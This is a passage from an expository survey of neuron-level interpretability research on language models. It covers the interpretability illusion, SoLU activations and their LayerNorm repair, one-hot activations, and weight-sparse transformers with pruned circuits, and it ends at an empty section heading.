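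In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) changed the concept labels drastically and checked whether various scores responded. Correlation on a mixture of top and random text was among the popular measures that failed this test. One possible reason is that a few random excerpts rarely reveal that a description is too broad. If a description wrongly covers a topic that appears in one excerpt out of 50, five random excerpts will include that topic only about 10 percent of the time, and otherwise the error won't lower the score.

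The cost of describing features has continued to fall. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that it could describe 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), descriptions improve when they include what a unit promotes in the output as well as what activates it. The paper also covers a method that draws examples from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters and describes each cluster separately.

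*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also gives each neuron several descriptions. One language model lists everything that might explain the neuron's top examples, another breaks the list into single conditions, and a clustering step merges the similar ones. A third model then rewrites the descriptions over about five rounds to raise their scores, which improved by 0.05 to 0.10. Neurons had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

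These counts suggest that polysemantic neurons are common, but the numbers depend on how readily the pipeline splits or merges meanings. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish a polysemantic neuron from a faceted one, which responds to different things with a shared meaning. A faceted neuron for cutlery might produce separate clusters for knives, forks and spoons, so counting clusters could make it look as polysemantic as a neuron that responds to dice and poetry.

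### The interpretability illusion

Nearly all these methods start from a neuron's top activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can mislead researchers. In Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped there. The units that Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues annotated averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

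They traced the illusion mainly to two facts about BERT. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, which is probably true of the Wikipedia model too. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. Some units track something more general. Within one dataset, about a quarter of word-unit pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the unit's activation rose. Only 7.4 percent showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia text.

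More varied text helps with this problem, but a list of top activations still leaves out the rest of the neuron's range. For example, other inputs activate the "social security" neurons more strongly than that phrase does, so a list of their top activations might not contain it at all. In the toy models, too, a neuron's secondary features appeared only at lower activations. The same caution applies to experiments that judge neurons by their top activations, such as the SoLU experiments.

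A neuron's weaker activations can also affect the output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) measured this in an image network by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how much the network's predictions worsened on each input. Accounting for most of a neuron's effect required including a large fraction of all inputs, not just those that activated it most. Choi and colleagues noticed something similar in Llama, where the neurons that contributed most to a given behaviour often had activations outside the range their descriptions covered.

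Because gated neurons can be negative as well as positive, Choi and colleagues wrote two descriptions for each Llama neuron, one for each sign. The two are often related. For example, one neuron is most positive on phrases like "east coast" and "eastern Sierra" and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest, which looks more like a scale from west to east than two separate features. The positive and negative meanings of neuron 9005 in Gemma, by contrast, have nothing obvious in common.

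### Neurons against random directions

If the neuron basis is privileged in practice, neurons should be easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. Early comparisons found no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) ranked images of handwritten digits by how strongly they activated a hidden unit, then by their activation along random directions. In both cases, the top images shared a recognisable stroke.

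Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this kind of test with annotators who didn't know whether they were looking at top-activating or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 percent of units, 82 percent of random directions and 14 percent of random sets of sentences. The samples were small (25 units and 33 directions), but there is no sign that the units were more likely to show a pattern than random directions.

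That result is weak evidence about feedforward neurons, though, because the BERT units were coordinates of the model's final hidden state. This state is part of the residual stream, where nothing in the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. If top activations make almost any direction look meaningful, they are also a poor way to detect a difference between neurons and other directions, even where one exists.

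Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for directions that are easier to describe. They started from a random direction, then repeatedly wrote a description and adjusted the direction to fit it. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer therefore has directions that are much easier to describe than its typical neuron. But the search optimised these directions for the score, so the gap doesn't show whether neurons are better than an arbitrary set of axes.

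De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, made a fairer comparison. For each coordinate of one model, they found the coordinate of another model that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the axes. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in every pair. They also matched human brain recordings and linguistic features slightly better on average. But rotations optimised to match these targets did far better than the original axes, so most of the relevant structure doesn't lie along the original axes.

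This test also examined the residual stream, so it adds to the evidence that training can make the stream's axes special. In Pythia, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that some stream coordinates may get most of their input from a few feedforward neurons and so take on those neurons' selectivity, but they haven't tested this.

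Gurnee and colleagues ran the most direct test on feedforward neurons. They multiplied the activations of layers 1 to 4 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by a random matrix to get as many random directions as neurons. They then picked the 100 neurons and the 100 random directions whose average activation differed most between a two-word phrase and similar word pairs. They trained a separate probe on each neuron and each direction, and compared the best 50 from each set. Neurons predicted the phrases better than random directions did. Probes that could use several neurons also generally had lower loss than probes that could use the same number of random directions.

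The selection was the same in both bases, so the neurons' advantage can't come from having more candidates to choose from. A broader comparison in the same paper doesn't rule out that explanation, because it used the $k$ best neurons but $k$ unselected random directions. The neurons would probably do better in that comparison even if their axes were arbitrary.

The fairer test is good evidence that the neuron basis is privileged in practice, at least for two-word phrases in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the neuron basis's advantage, since telling a phrase from similar word pairs is easy and random directions can exploit differences in the surrounding text. The same test on context features in the middle layers would be more informative, because they found the neurons that looked most monosemantic there.

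## Softmax linear units: an activation function meant to give neurons one meaning

The surveys of Pythia and GPT-2 tried to interpret neurons in existing models. In *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022), the same paper that defines a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic instead tried to design a model whose neurons would be easier to interpret. They replaced the nonlinearity in the feedforward layer with one that makes neurons compete, trained models of up to 50 billion parameters, and tested whether people found the neurons easier to understand.

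### From GELU to SoLU

The baseline models used GELU, which is approximately

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \approx x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x).$$

The sigmoid factor is close to 1 when $x$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $x$ is large and negative. Each neuron's factor depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

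$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)} .$$

The softmax factors add up to 1, so a neuron can get a larger factor only if other neurons get smaller ones. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with three inputs to a layer of four neurons, giving rounded results. To two decimals they are:

| Input | GELU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
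| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

With GELU, an input of 1 always gives 0.85. With SoLU it gives 0.25 when the other neurons also have inputs of 1, and 0.02 when two of them have inputs of 4. This suppression of weak neurons by strong ones is called lateral inhibition, a term from neuroscience.

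SoLU also treats a feature differently depending on whether it lies along one neuron's axis. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU gives outputs of length 3.79 and 1. SoLU therefore still makes the neuron axes special, even though, unlike ReLU and GELU, it doesn't act on each neuron separately.

### Why competition should favour single neurons

The simplest argument is that a feature with its own neuron passes through the activation function nearly intact, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks, so training should tend to move features onto single neurons.

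Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, gives another argument in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. If a neuron responds to several features, the model needs other active neurons to tell which one is present. For example, each of the three Pythia neurons for "social security" also responds to unrelated phrases, and only their sum identifies "social security". Lateral inhibition makes this harder, because a strongly active neuron suppresses the others needed to identify the feature.

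SoLU's output also grows faster than its input. In a layer of four neurons where the other three have inputs of 0, doubling one neuron's input from 1 to 2 roughly triples its output, from 0.48 to 1.42. This favours one strong activation over several weak ones.

SoLU shrinks outputs more in a wide layer than in the four-neuron examples. If one neuron out of 4,096 has an input of 4 and the rest have inputs of 0, the softmax denominator is about 4,150 and the neuron's output is only 0.05. An input of 12 would give an output of 11.7. A neuron representing a feature in a real layer therefore outputs close to its full input only if that input is large or the other neurons' inputs are strongly negative. In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues applied the softmax to separate blocks of neurons so that each processor could work on its own block. In informal checks, this made little difference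 to the results.

### The cost and its repair

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. The drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues note that this would be expected if models benefit from superposition and SoLU prevents it.

A more ordinary explanation is that badly scaled activations may have caused part of the lost performance. The outputs of a SoLU layer add up to a weighted average of its inputs, so their sum can never exceed the largest input. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, all with inputs of 2, their GELU outputs add up to about 1,940 and their SoLU outputs to 2. Larger weights could make up for a constant difference in scale, but this difference changes from one token to the next.

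Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm between SoLU and the layer's second matrix to control the scale of the activations. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Adding it eliminated the performance penalty.

"Softmax Linear Units" measures each SoLU model's performance by taking the size of the baseline model that would reach the same loss and dividing it by the SoLU model's own size. A SoLU model with 1 billion parameters that matched a baseline with 2 billion would have a ratio of 2. The ratio stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 for models from 1 to 64 layers, and was 1.01 at 50 billion parameters. In most cases the losses differed by no more than 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), on losses of 1.6 to 3 nats.

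Results on seven downstream tests were also similar overall. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Superposition should help a model store rare facts, so the TriviaQA result might reflect a real drawback of SoLU, but one test out of seven is weak evidence. SoLU's extra computation slowed training by less than 1 percent. The SoLU models used the baseline's training settings, so settings chosen for SoLU might have improved their performance.

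### What LayerNorm lets through

The repair is suspect because LayerNorm removes the overall shrinking that SoLU introduces. Leaving out the learned scale and shift and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \mathrm{mean}(z)}{\mathrm{std}(z)} .$$

Multiplying $z$ by a positive number $c$ also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by $c$, so $\mathrm{LN}(cz) = \mathrm{LN}(z)$. The softmax denominator $Z = \sum_j \exp(x_j)$ is one positive number shared by the whole layer. Therefore

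$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{Z}\; x\cdot\exp(x)\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x\cdot\exp(x)) .$$

The softmax denominator does not affect the model's outputs. Elhage and colleagues note that one could train a model with $x\cdot\exp(x)$ as its activation function and switch to SoLU afterwards without changing its outputs, apart from rounding. Only the activations before LayerNorm would change, and those are the ones they interpreted.

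A small example shows how a suppressed feature can recover. Suppose one feature has its own neuron and gives the input (4, 0, 0, 0), while another is spread evenly over two of the four neurons and gives (1, 1, 0, 0). (A vector with four equal entries wouldn't work here, because subtracting the mean would reduce it to zero.)

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
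| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.52 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature's vector is about a seventh as long as the other one, but LayerNorm then makes them equally long. With $x\cdot\exp(x)$ instead of SoLU, (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (2.72, 2.72, 0, 0), and LayerNorm still gives (1, 1, −1, −1).

Some competition remains, because a strongly active neuron raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides everything, and this shrinks the differences between weakly active neurons. For the input (1, 1, 4, 0), where the third neuron is strongly active as well, the values after LayerNorm are roughly (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60). The spread-out feature now separates the first two neurons from the fourth by only 0.03, compared with 2 when the third neuron was inactive.

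This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present. The others remain spread over many neurons as small activations, and have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present and LayerNorm scales them up. Elhage and colleagues call this "smuggling" features through SoLU.

They tested the idea by looking at inputs across a neuron's whole range, before and after LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when describing parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, so it may be biased, but the team found the effect striking enough to believe.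 They didn't compare the neuron with a GELU neuron, so the test doesn't show whether SoLU neurons are more or less mixed than ordinary ones after LayerNorm.

Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, looked for smuggling in a one-layer SoLU model and found no compelling evidence of it. They found no distinct group of neurons that activated weakly before LayerNorm but whose removal after it would change the loss a lot. They also picked tokens where the feedforward layer mattered but no single neuron was prominent, and found that LayerNorm scaled up activations on these tokens no more than on random ones.

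This is only weak evidence against smuggling. Bagiński and colleagues did the work quickly at a hackathon, didn't check it carefully, and consider the question unresolved. If a feature is spread over hundreds of small activations, each activation should have only a small effect, so a search for individually important weak neurons could miss the feature. A one-layer model is also a poor test, because SoLU without LayerNorm hurt small models least.

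### The blinded test

Establishing what a single neuron does can take a lot of work. An earlier team wrote two papers about a handful of neurons that detect curves in images. Elhage and colleagues wanted to compare hundreds of neurons, so they used a quicker test of whether a neuron looks interpretable at first glance.

For each neuron, an evaluator from the research team saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with darker shading for stronger activations. The evaluator had one to two minutes to find a rule, such as "the word 'apple'" or "any phrase relating to music". The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. The evaluators didn't know which model a neuron came from.

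They judged 660 neurons. At each of five model sizes, 60 came from a SoLU model and 60 from its baseline. The other 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU.

| Model | Baseline | Extra LayerNorm only | SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about halfway between the other two (16 layers only) | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | not tested | 42% |

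With 60 neurons per model, each percentage has a standard error of about 6 points. A gap of about 25 points at four different sizes is therefore unlikely to be chance. At 64 layers, the counts are about 25 neurons and 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes. But SoLU may simply help less in very large models.

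Results from the model with only the extra LayerNorm suggest that LayerNorm accounts for part of the improvement, though 60 neurons are too few to say how much. The placement of LayerNorm may also affect neurons in other models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined Meta's OPT models and found that the 350-million-parameter version lacked the sparse neurons the other versions had, which respond to a few specific words or phrases. It is also the only version that applies LayerNorm after its attention and feedforward layers. This is weak evidence about SoLU, because it comes from a single model with a different arrangement.

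The way the test displayed activations may also have favoured SoLU. Suppose a neuron has an input of 4 on its main word and 1 on an unrelated word in the same passage. The weaker activation is 21 percent as strong as the main one with GELU, but only about 1 percent as strong with SoLU, if the softmax denominators at the two tokens are similar. The shading on the unrelated word would then be barely visible with SoLU, even though the neuron's inputs were the same as with GELU.

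One result fits this concern. Of three evaluators, the one less willing to ignore small activations rated about 20 percent of baseline neurons as interpretable, while the other two rated about 40 percent as interpretable. All three rated about 60 percent of SoLU neurons as interpretable. Elhage and colleagues take this as a sign that SoLU's benefit might be larger under a stricter standard. But SoLU might equally have made the small activations too faint for a strict evaluator to notice.

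The passages were also chosen because they activated the neuron, so an evaluator might conclude that a neuron responds to phrases about music without seeing the many such phrases that leave it inactive.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean high activations. They now think the measure is "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim for monosemantic models. If a design mainly weakens secondary features, like those of many neurons in the toy models, its neurons will pass a test based on top activations while keeping their other meanings.

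### Kinds of neuron at different depths

The team also explored the SoLU models informally, beginning with a one-layer model. A neuron in a one-layer model affects the output only through its value vector, so one can check an interpretation by seeing which tokens the neuron makes more likely. One neuron responds to base64 text, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. It raises the probability of tokens that randomly mix capital and small letters and lowers the probability of common English words. The neuron's inputs and outputs support the same interpretation, which is better evidence than a list of top activations.

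In larger models, different kinds of neuron appeared at different depths:

| Position | Typical role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Recognise a word or phrase made of several tokens, or a token in a particular language | "Trend" followed by "ing"; "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans; "<" in Python, in chat logs or in HTML |
| Middle layers | Represent more abstract properties | Numbers that count people; clauses that describe music |
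| Late layers | Produce a word one token at a time | After "st", promote "rag" to write "stragglers"; after "n", promote "app" to write "nappies" |

Elhage and colleagues call the early role de-tokenization and the late role re-tokenization. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces that often have no meaning of their own, so the early layers have to rebuild words from them. The late layers turn words back into pieces. The "nappies" neuron in effect adds a word to the model's output vocabulary, one that is available only after the letter "n" in a suitable context.

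Some neurons in small models seemed to split in larger ones. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers became several neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Many neurons in early layers follow the pattern "token X in language Y", so they might form a family that researchers could study together.

These are selected examples, and the team didn't systematically compare SoLU models with ordinary ones. They did report that they had made almost no progress in understanding early neurons in ordinary models despite much effort, but had easily understood many in SoLU models. In Pythia, which doesn't use SoLU, the early neurons for phrases were polysemantic. Nanda's glossary therefore interprets the SoLU examples cautiously, as evidence of features important enough for the model to represent, though the neurons may also represent other things.

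### Joining tokens into words in other models

Later research confirmed that ordinary models also rebuild words in their early layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studied how attention contributes to this in GPT-2, using only the model's weights. Some attention heads in the first layer link tokens that belong together. At the token "iens", for instance, one head gives its highest score to an earlier "sap", which completes "sapiens".

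*From Tokens to Words* (2024) took words split into several tokens and compared each feedforward layer's output with the model's embedding of the whole word. The two matched in at least one layer for 70 percent of words. Matches appeared earlier and more often in the feedforward outputs than in the residual stream, which suggests that the feedforward layers also help build the representation of the whole word.

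In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the roles of attention and the feedforward layer in Llama-2-7B. They split words that are normally a single token into two tokens, then measured how closely the model's internal state near the end resembled its state for the intact word. The model recovered some words, such as "poor" from "po" and "or", but not others, such as "error" from "err" and "or".

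They then copied activations from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. All the copied activations came from the model's second layer:

| Pair of words | Attention output copied | Feedforward output copied |
|---|---|---|
| Different first token, same second token ("po" + "or" and "err" + "or") | 53% of the gap closed | Smaller effect than attention |
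| Same first token, different second token ("fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od") | 1% of the gap closed | 53% of the gap closed |

Attention therefore brings information about the first token to the position of the second, where the feedforward layer combines it with the second token. The same pattern appeared in twelve models from eight families.

Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the feedforward output by factors from 0 to 4. The similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor went from 0 to 1, then declined. They conclude that the layer doesn't retrieve discrete entries, contrary to the key-value account. That conclusion seems too strong, because scaling a retrieved value vector would also change the residual stream smoothly, so a lookup could produce a similar curve. The experiment also scales the whole layer's output, so it can't show whether individual neurons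 stand for individual words, as some seemed to in the SoLU models.

### Later work with SoLU models

Nanda trained and released small SoLU models with up to 12 layers and about 340 million parameters. SoLU hasn't become standard, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU transformers "uncommon". But researchers still use the small models. In August 2026, the download page for Nanda's one-layer *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code* showed 23,007 downloads in the previous month.

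Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, tested an automatic way of describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model. For each of the model's 18,432 neurons, the method takes ten passages that strongly activate it and removes words that don't affect the activation. It then substitutes similar words to find more examples, and combines the results into a graph of the tokens and contexts that activate the neuron. The graph can predict when the neuron will activate on new text.

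The graphs' average F1 score on ten other strongly activating passages per neuron fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A simple table of tokens that had activated the neuron before scored 0.53 and 0.27 in those layers. The graphs describe early neurons fairly well, but they rely on exact words and miss much of what later, more abstract neurons respond to.

Some neurons' graphs also fell into separate parts, which suggests that those neurons are polysemantic. One neuron responded to a Dutch phrase, the English phrase "a fun, over the top" and a Swedish phrase. Only activations above half of a neuron's maximum counted as firing, so at least some SoLU neurons mix meanings even in the upper half of their range. Foote and colleagues didn't run the method on a GELU model, so the scores don't show whether SoLU made the neurons easier to describe.

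In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared SoLU and GELU models, using Nanda's three-layer and four-layer versions. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear map between the two residual streams. At every joining layer they tried, putting SoLU layers before GELU layers gave a higher loss than putting GELU layers first. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much information the hidden layers can represent.

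If so, SoLU has a drawback that doesn't show up in the overall loss. But the experiment can't easily separate that explanation from differences in how well the later layers work with input from another model. Two copies of a GELU model were also harder to join than two copies of a SoLU model. The models had only 9.4 and 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for larger models.

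### Whether SoLU succeeded

Elhage and colleagues consider SoLU an improvement overall. It let them study neurons they couldn't understand before, including many in the first feedforward layer, without lowering the model's performance. Two models can perform equally well even if one has internal activations that are easier for people to read. This encouraged the researchers to look for other designs, though Anthropic later concluded that such designs can't be enough.

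They also recognise that someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm might believe they understood every feature in the layer, while features essential to the model's performance were hidden in small activations. A SoLU model would then be harder to understand fully than an ordinary one, even if its neurons looked easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes more generally that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition.

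Nanda guesses that SoLU improves interpretability, but not by much, and that substantial superposition remains. This guess fits the evidence better than the headline rise from 35 to 60 percent does. In the blinded test, people could explain more neurons from their strongest activations, which is useful for finding features, but those neurons could still have more than one meaning.

Adding LayerNorm could have restored performance by correcting the scale of the activations, which also weakens the experiment as evidence for superposition. Elhage and colleagues describe the recovery as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. A further experiment could help distinguish the two explanations by correcting the scale while still suppressing spread-out features, and checking whether the performance penalty returns.

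A better test of interpretability would compare SoLU and GELU neurons across their whole range of activations, measured after LayerNorm in the SoLU model. Nanda's smallest models suit this test well, because the SoLU and GELU versions with the same number of layers started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order.

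## One-hot activations, sparse weights and mixtures of experts

SoLU makes neurons compete, but the LayerNorm that restores its performance also lets the model spread features across many neurons again. Other designs constrain the network more strictly. Anthropic trained models in which only one neuron in a layer can be active at a time, and OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Mixture-of-experts models, which companies build for efficiency, also limit which neurons each token can use, because a token passes through only a few of a layer's experts.

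### One active neuron at a time

A layer has one-hot activations if exactly one of its neurons is nonzero at each token. Its activations then always lie along the neuron axes, which are orthogonal, so it can't represent features in superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe several attempts at Anthropic to train models with sparse activations, including one-hot ones. They had expected each neuron to respond to a single feature and the loss to be much higher. The training eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features.

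They explain this with a small example. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each has its own correct next token. The model's only information about which feature is present comes from a single neuron, which is either on or off. The loss is cross-entropy, as in language model training. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

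- Suppose the neuron fires only on A. When A is present, the model predicts the right token with certainty and the loss is 0. The other three-quarters of the time, it has to spread its prediction evenly over three tokens, and the loss is $\ln 3$. The average is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- Suppose the neuron fires on both A and B. Whether it is on or off, two tokens remain possible, so the loss is always $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

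The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss. Bricken and colleagues conclude that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent more features with polysemantic neurons rather than fewer features with monosemantic ones, even when superposition is impossible. They therefore don't believe that changing the architecture can produce a fully monosemantic language model.

They make an exception for models trained on squared error. Calculating both losses for the same example shows why:

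| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 | 0.5 |

A neuron for A alone gives the same squared error as a neuron for A and B, so minimizing that error doesn't favour either.

### How far the example goes

The neuron for A and B does best because an on-off neuron conveys most when it fires half the time. In this kind of example, a neuron that fires on a share $p$ of tokens lowers the cross-entropy by

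$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. The result therefore depends on how common the features are. If A is present half the time and the other three share the rest equally, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.55 and a neuron for A and B gives 0.61, so the monosemantic neuron is better.

Few features of text are that common, and the argument holds up well for rare ones. A neuron for one feature that is present on 1 percent of tokens lowers the loss by 0.056. If it also fires on a second, equally rare feature, it lowers the loss by 0.098, but two neurons with one feature each would lower it by 0.112. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives lower cross-entropy only when there is no spare neuron for the second feature. Language models probably do lack spare neurons, but that depends on the size of the layer, and a different design could change it.

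One-hot training makes the shortage of neurons extreme because only one neuron can be active at each token. A single word can be in French, part of a recipe and plural, but a one-hot layer with 4,096 neurons can represent only one of 4,096 things at a time, apart from differences in activation strength. We would therefore expect polysemantic neurons in such a model, and finding them is weak evidence about layers where hundreds of neurons can be active together.

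Bricken and colleagues also published no data from these experiments, such as model sizes, losses or how they judged the neurons. The example proves that a polysemantic neuron can be the best choice even without superposition. The claim that this happens "generally" depends on the unpublished runs and on extending the example to large networks, where other neurons and layers also carry information about which feature is present.

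### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. At OpenAI, they trained models resembling GPT-2 on Python code. Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. After every optimiser step, the training procedure keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with dense matrices and gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

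At that level, a neuron reads on average about two of the residual stream's 2,048 coordinates. Reading a feature spread over 50 coordinates would take 50 nonzero weights, so the limit favors features that occupy few coordinates. It also gives the stream a privileged basis by design, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

In most places in the network, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations, which is a far milder restriction than one-hot activations. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helps, but too much worsens the tradeoff between performance and interpretability.

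To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and reads from or writes to single stream coordinates. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

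The search attaches an on-off switch to every node. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training data. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. A switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86 percent. The interpretability score is the average number of edges across tasks, where fewer is better.

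Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer produce two signals. The first is positive at either kind of opening quotation mark, and the second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

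### What sparsity costs

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its training loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. A wider model has more places to put its nonzero weights, and each neuron has fewer of them. Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

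A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as a dense model of similar ability. Better training methods could remove part of this gap, because the current method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Another part comes from the hardware, because the fast circuits on a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that could handle scattered weights.

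Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look in them for mechanisms that also occur in dense models. In preliminary experiments, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

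### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit is useful only if the whole model computes its answer the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one of the three tasks the advantage was smaller and appeared in only two of the sparse models.

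Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she". Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so pruning can assemble a working circuit from parts that do something else.

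Some nodes also changed meaning. One node had a negative value on female names in the pruned model and a positive value on male names in the original. In another test, where each sentence contained two names of the same gender, the full model chose the right pronoun 81 percent of the time, but many pruned circuits got nearly all of these cases wrong. This happened because pruning had used only sentences with one male and one female name, where a simpler rule also works.

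Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. His experiments also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values, which he later thought may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on how well the pruned model performs. Their circuit for nested lists averages a bracket signal over the whole context, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and cause an error. The unpruned model made that error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

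Even a faithful circuit doesn't show what its neurons do on other text. Gao and colleagues checked some nodes on the full range of training data and found that some, but not all, were exactly monosemantic. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues didn't estimate what share of all neurons is monosemantic.

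### One weight at a time

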